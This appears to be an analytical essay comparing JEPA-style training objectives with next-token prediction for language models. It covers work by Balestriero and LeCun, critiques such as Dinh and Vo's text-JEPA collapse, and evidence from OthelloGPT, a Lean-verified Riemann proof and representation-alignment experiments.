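LLM-JEPA needs data that come in natural pairs, which *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) identifies as its main limitation. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero removed that requirement in *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026). As an LLM reads a text, its representation changes with every token and traces a path through a high-dimensional space. The researchers hypothesize that the path of an error-free text is nearly straight over short stretches, and they penalize bends in the path.

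At each step, training picks three positions s < r < t in the text and adds a small multiple of

1 − cos(h_t − h_r, h_r − h_s)

to the next-token loss, where h is the representation at each position and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two movements. The penalty is 0 if the path continues straight ahead, 1 if it turns at a right angle and 2 if it reverses. The network has already computed these representations, so the extra cost is negligible.

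On the synthetic regular expressions, a model trained this way on one-sixteenth of the data matched ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. The researchers repeated the smaller dataset 16 times as often, so the method reduced the data needed but not the computation. They present this as a violation of the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its training data. But those laws mainly describe pretraining on broad text, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on one narrow task.

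Another of their tests used two endings for regular expressions that don't change what the expressions match. The new method reproduced the rarer ending 68 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 32 percent for LLM-JEPA. The researchers take this as evidence that the method preserves diversity. This success is odd for a method descended from JEPAs, because the choice of ending is the kind of surface detail that Balestriero thinks a model should not need to predict.

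### A JEPA without next-token prediction

In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) trained a text encoder with only the JEPA loss. They hid stretches of one to five tokens and trained the encoder to predict the representations of the hidden tokens. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older kind of language model that predicts the hidden tokens themselves, on the same 3 million sentences.

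The JEPA's representations had collapsed, so a linear classifier could not make good use of them. The JEPA scored 50.0 percent on the IMDB film reviews, which is chance, compared with 81.9 percent for BERT. It also scored at chance on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it retrieved no relevant documents in two search tests.

Dinh and Vo trace the failure to the number of ways a sentence can continue. Suppose "great" and "dull" are equally likely to complete "The film was", and the encoder places them at +1 and −1 on a line. A JEPA trained on squared error can make only one prediction, and the best one is the average, 0, which represents neither word and has an expected error of 1. The encoder can reduce the error to zero by moving both words to 0, but this erases the difference between praise and criticism. A model that predicts tokens can give each word a probability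 of one-half.

Balestriero wants to merge possible continuations in his example about the length of a film, where every duration could share one representation. But the JEPA loss doesn't separate that helpful merger from the harmful one, because it favors discarding whatever can't be predicted from the visible text, whether or not a later task will need it. Larger views might help, because the rest of a review usually reveals whether the writer liked the film. Hiding a few tokens at a time is a hard test for a method designed to avoid predicting individual tokens.

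The experiment was also small. Even BERT did worse on these reviews than the word-counting classifier of 2011. The JEPA used a slow-moving target encoder rather than SIGReg to prevent collapse. Dinh and Vo agree that SIGReg would rule out this kind of collapse, but they argue that it would not make the missing text any more predictable. SIGReg controls the overall spread of the representations, so a model could satisfy it with variation that has nothing to do with the context. Two other joint-embedding methods with explicit safeguards against collapse reached only 63 and 64 percent on the film reviews under the same masking, which gives the argument some support. Dinh and Vo predict that a text JEPA with SIGReg would avoid collapse and still fall well short of BERT, but they have not yet trained one.

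## Where he agrees with LeCun, and what scaling proponents reply

LeCun, who co-wrote many of Balestriero's papers on JEPAs, draws on the same ideas to reach a much broader conclusion, that LLMs are useful tools but will not lead to human-level intelligence. Balestriero accepts several of LeCun's premises but is not on record as accepting that conclusion.

### LeCun's case against LLMs

In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University on 1 April, LeCun (2026) argued that agents built on LLMs cannot predict the effects of their actions. An agent is a system that acts, for example by running code or operating a robot. In his account, an LLM agent goes straight from the current situation to an action. He wants agents to use a world model to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

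LeCun also argued that text is too narrow a source of data. An LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and received about 2 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, or 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes in all. This comparison is weaker than it looks because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and LeCun himself thinks a model should ignore most of the detail.

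In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview by the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun explained why assigning a probability to every possible outcome works for text but not for video. A language model can do this for the next token because its vocabulary is finite, but no model can do it for every possible video frame, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. He granted that predicting every detail is "not too much of a problem" in language.

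LeCun's other objection in the interview with Manyika is that LLMs don't search for the best answer. They produce one token after another and feed each back in as input, as he had described in a set of slides (LeCun, 2025). Some systems generate many answers and use a second network to choose among them, but he considers those "no longer pure LLMs".

LeCun accepts that LLMs do well at programming and mathematics. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that these tasks involve predictable sequences, whereas most real-world information is much harder to predict. But Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him calling the industry's expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he explained at a conference in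 July why he considers LLMs a dead end.

### What Balestriero shares

Balestriero agrees with LeCun that models should usually predict representations rather than raw data, and he works on the same kind of world model. He co-authored *LeWAM* (October 2026), which describes a JEPA for controlling robots. A single model learns both to propose actions and to predict the representation of what follows, so it can act directly or compare several proposals first. On tasks that require touching and moving objects, it succeeded 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 28.6 percent for earlier JEPAs. On long tasks, the figures were 46.2 and 10.9 percent.

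Balestriero's criticism of LLMs is narrower than LeCun's. He argues that next-token training is too expensive for some tasks and poorly suited to others, and he bases this on comparisons such as one between pretrained and untrained text classifiers. He has not argued that LLMs can't plan or that they will never reach human-level intelligence.

Balestriero goes further than LeCun does in his talks in one respect, though. His complaint is largely about language, which LeCun treats as the easy case, where predicting the raw data "works great". But the two men have tried to improve language models together, in LLM-JEPA and Semantic Tube Prediction, despite LeCun's advice at Brown that anyone interested in human-level AI should not work on LLMs.

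### The connection with AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to build world models at a new company, AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 29 October 2026) lists AMI Labs as an affiliation for both, alongside their universities.

This gives Balestriero an interest in the outcome. AMI has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University, and it benefits if investors and customers believe that LLMs are reaching their limits. His affiliation doesn't show what he is paid or whether he owns shares. His experiment with text classifiers and his 2025 interview also came before LeCun founded the company, so it can't be why he first became skeptical. But in 2024 he warned that companies exaggerate because their market value depends on it, and readers can reasonably apply that warning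 to his own comparisons between JEPAs and LLMs.

### The scaling proponents' reply

The best-known argument for next-token prediction comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, he imagined a model reading a detective novel up to the point where the detective is about to name the culprit. To predict that name well, the model must have followed the plot and the clues. More generally, whatever shaped a text can help to predict it, so a model that keeps getting better at prediction has to represent more of what shaped the text.

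The argument shows that training rewards understanding, but the reward can be tiny. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and five equally likely suspects. Solving the case lowers the loss on one token by log 5, about 1.6, and the average loss over the book by about 0.000016. A model gains far more from learning grammar and common phrases. Scaling proponents can answer that this is why models need so much data and computation, since they learn the subtler patterns after the easy ones. Balestriero could accept this and still call it an inefficient way to learn to follow a plot.

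In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that it is also a mistake to assume a training objective determines what a network computes inside. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. He also cites a study of how Claude, Anthropic's model, predicts where a line of text will break. Claude tracks the number of characters already in the line by representing the count as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and it compares the count with other quantities by rotating the curve. Next-token training produced this mechanism, but nobody could have guessed it from the objective.

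Balestriero asks whether another training objective would produce useful mechanisms sooner or more reliably than next-token prediction. Alexander's point refutes the claim that LLMs cannot think because they "just predict the next token", but Balestriero doesn't make that claim.

Scaling proponents have replied to LeCun and to dismissals of LLMs in general, but they seem not to have published a reply to Balestriero by name. The closest is Dinh and Vo's criticism of text JEPAs, which addresses his method rather than his doubts about LLMs.

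### Can token prediction lead to reasoning?

Some of the clearest evidence that token prediction can produce a world model comes from OthelloGPT, a small transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) cites experiments in which a linear probe recovered the positions of the pieces from the model's internal representations with more than 99 percent accuracy, even though the model had never seen a board. Othello is an unusually favorable case because the moves determine the board completely, whereas ordinary text gives only partial information about the world.

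Recent mathematics is stronger evidence about reasoning. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Claude could not have retrieved the proof from its training data, because the proof did not yet exist. Balestriero's 2024 description of AI as "a very effective information retriever" does not fit the systems of late 2026.

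The proof is also strong evidence against the claim that LLM-based systems cannot reason or solve new problems. At Brown, LeCun asked why AI systems can't use search to solve a problem the first time they see it. He could reply that mathematics consists of symbols and that a system with search is not a pure LLM. The claim could then still hold for pure LLMs, but it would be much less relevant to the industry he criticizes, which sells systems that combine an LLM with other methods.

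For the same reason, we can't tell from the proof how much next-token pretraining contributed. Systems like Claude also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and they can use tools such as proof checkers. Pretraining still seems essential, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, and a network with random parameters would almost never produce one. If only one answer of 100 tokens is correct and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, random guessing finds it about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. A pretrained model starts with answers that are at least sensible. This shows that reinforcement learning needs a good starting point, but not that next-token prediction is the most efficient way to reach one.

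### Do the small experiments hold up at scale?

Most of Balestriero's results on language come from models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and techniques that help small models often matter less in large ones. His October paper with LeCun is his most direct attempt to answer this objection. It responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which reported that as language and vision models grow, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, and proposed that the models are converging on a shared representation of reality.

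The test of agreement uses 1,024 images with captions. For each image, a vision model finds the 10 most similar images, and a text model finds the 10 captions most similar to that image's caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, and unrelated models would score about 1 percent.

Balestriero and LeCun trained a text JEPA to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same image. They proved that, under idealized conditions, an image model and a text model trained this way learn the same representation, though one may be rotated relative to the other. If pairs of photographs and pairs of captions link the same scenes, both models solve the same problem from different inputs. The proof assumes that each caption fully determines its scene, which real captions don't.

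In the table, "bad views" are two partly masked copies of the same text. The three models with 109 million parameters were trained on the same texts from 940 million web images. The scores measure agreement with Meta's vision model DINOv2.

| Text model | Parameters | Shared neighbors (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| JEPA with good views | 109 million | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 15.4 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 15.1 |
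| Next-token prediction | 109 million | 11.1 |
| JEPA with bad views | 109 million | 8.8 |

The good-view JEPA reached 10.9 percent after 21.6 million training samples. Next-token prediction needed 900 million, about 42 times as many, to reach 11.1 percent. Balestriero and LeCun call next-token prediction "a remarkably inefficient route" to representations shared with vision.

Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, presented this result on the French news site Numerama as possible proof that an LLM's size does not determine its quality. The result is much more specific, because agreement with a vision model does not test reasoning, and an LLM has to represent many things that no photograph shows, such as whether an argument is valid. In the theory behind the paper, an author's choice of words is a nuisance that a good representation leaves out, but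 a model needs that information to write.

In the same table, the JEPA with bad views did worse than next-token prediction, so the gain comes from the choice of views and not from the use of a JEPA itself. Balestriero and LeCun say their main caveat is that good views are hard to find. Two of the three texts for each web image came from an AI captioner that had seen the image. In a smaller experiment, the score fell from 10.7 to 6.0 percent when they used only the original text and a paraphrase written without the image. Most books, legal documents and computer programs have no second description of the same scene to learn from.

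The advantage also seems to grow more slowly at larger scales. The researchers fitted a formula to smaller runs and used it to predict how often the right caption would rank first for an image. It worked well for 85 new runs of up to 133 million samples. At 320 million samples, it predicted 45.5 percent for good views, but the model reached only 41.8. Its prediction for bad views, 33.7 percent, was close to the actual 33.8. The longer run repeated the same data about 31 times, which may explain the shortfall.

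### Does language need a new objective?

Dubois rejects the choice between LLMs and world models. He defines a world model by its states, its possible actions and a rule for how actions change the state. For an LLM, the state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the rule is that the token joins the end of the text. Every LLM is a world model under this definition, but the rule is trivial and describes a document rather than the world. Evidence from inside networks such as OthelloGPT supports his case better than the definition does.

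His more useful idea is a spectrum of training objectives. Next-token prediction is at one end, followed by predicting several tokens at once, predicting a summary of the coming text, and predicting the model's own next representation. JEPA is at the other end. All of these except JEPA can use ordinary text from the internet. Predicting several tokens at once has improved results on a programming benchmark by 15 percent, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted it for its V3 model.

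Dubois thinks JEPAs face a severe shortage of data because they need recordings of actions and their results. He puts the supply at about a billion samples, compared with 10 trillion tokens of text. This is an obstacle for world models that plan actions, but not for Balestriero's text and image JEPAs, which learn without any record of actions.

Balestriero and LeCun also connect the two ends of this spectrum. They write the next-token loss as

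−⟨h, w_y⟩ + log Σ_v exp⟨h, w_v⟩,

where h represents the text so far, w_v is a list of numbers for token v, and y is the token that came next. The brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The first term rewards a match between the text and its next token, much as a JEPA rewards a match between two views. The second prevents collapse. If every token had the same list of numbers, the loss would be the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is no better than random guessing. On this account, an LLM already learns to match representations, and the disagreement is over what it should match.

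The case for replacing next-token prediction in language models is weak. LeCun grants that next-token prediction works, and Balestriero's own theory favors reconstruction when the data contain little irrelevant variation. Dinh and Vo add that any replacement would have to keep several possible continuations distinct, which next-token prediction does automatically. The evidence for adding a second objective to next-token prediction is better, though it comes mostly from fine-tuning on small datasets.

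LeCun and Balestriero have a stronger case in robotics, but LLMs are improving there too. At Brown, LeCun called current systems "completely helpless" in the physical world. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. It was far from helpless, but a simulation is more forgiving than the physical world, and this result can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training either. LeWAM's large reported gains are over earlier JEPAs, so they don't show whether it would control a robot better than an LLM.
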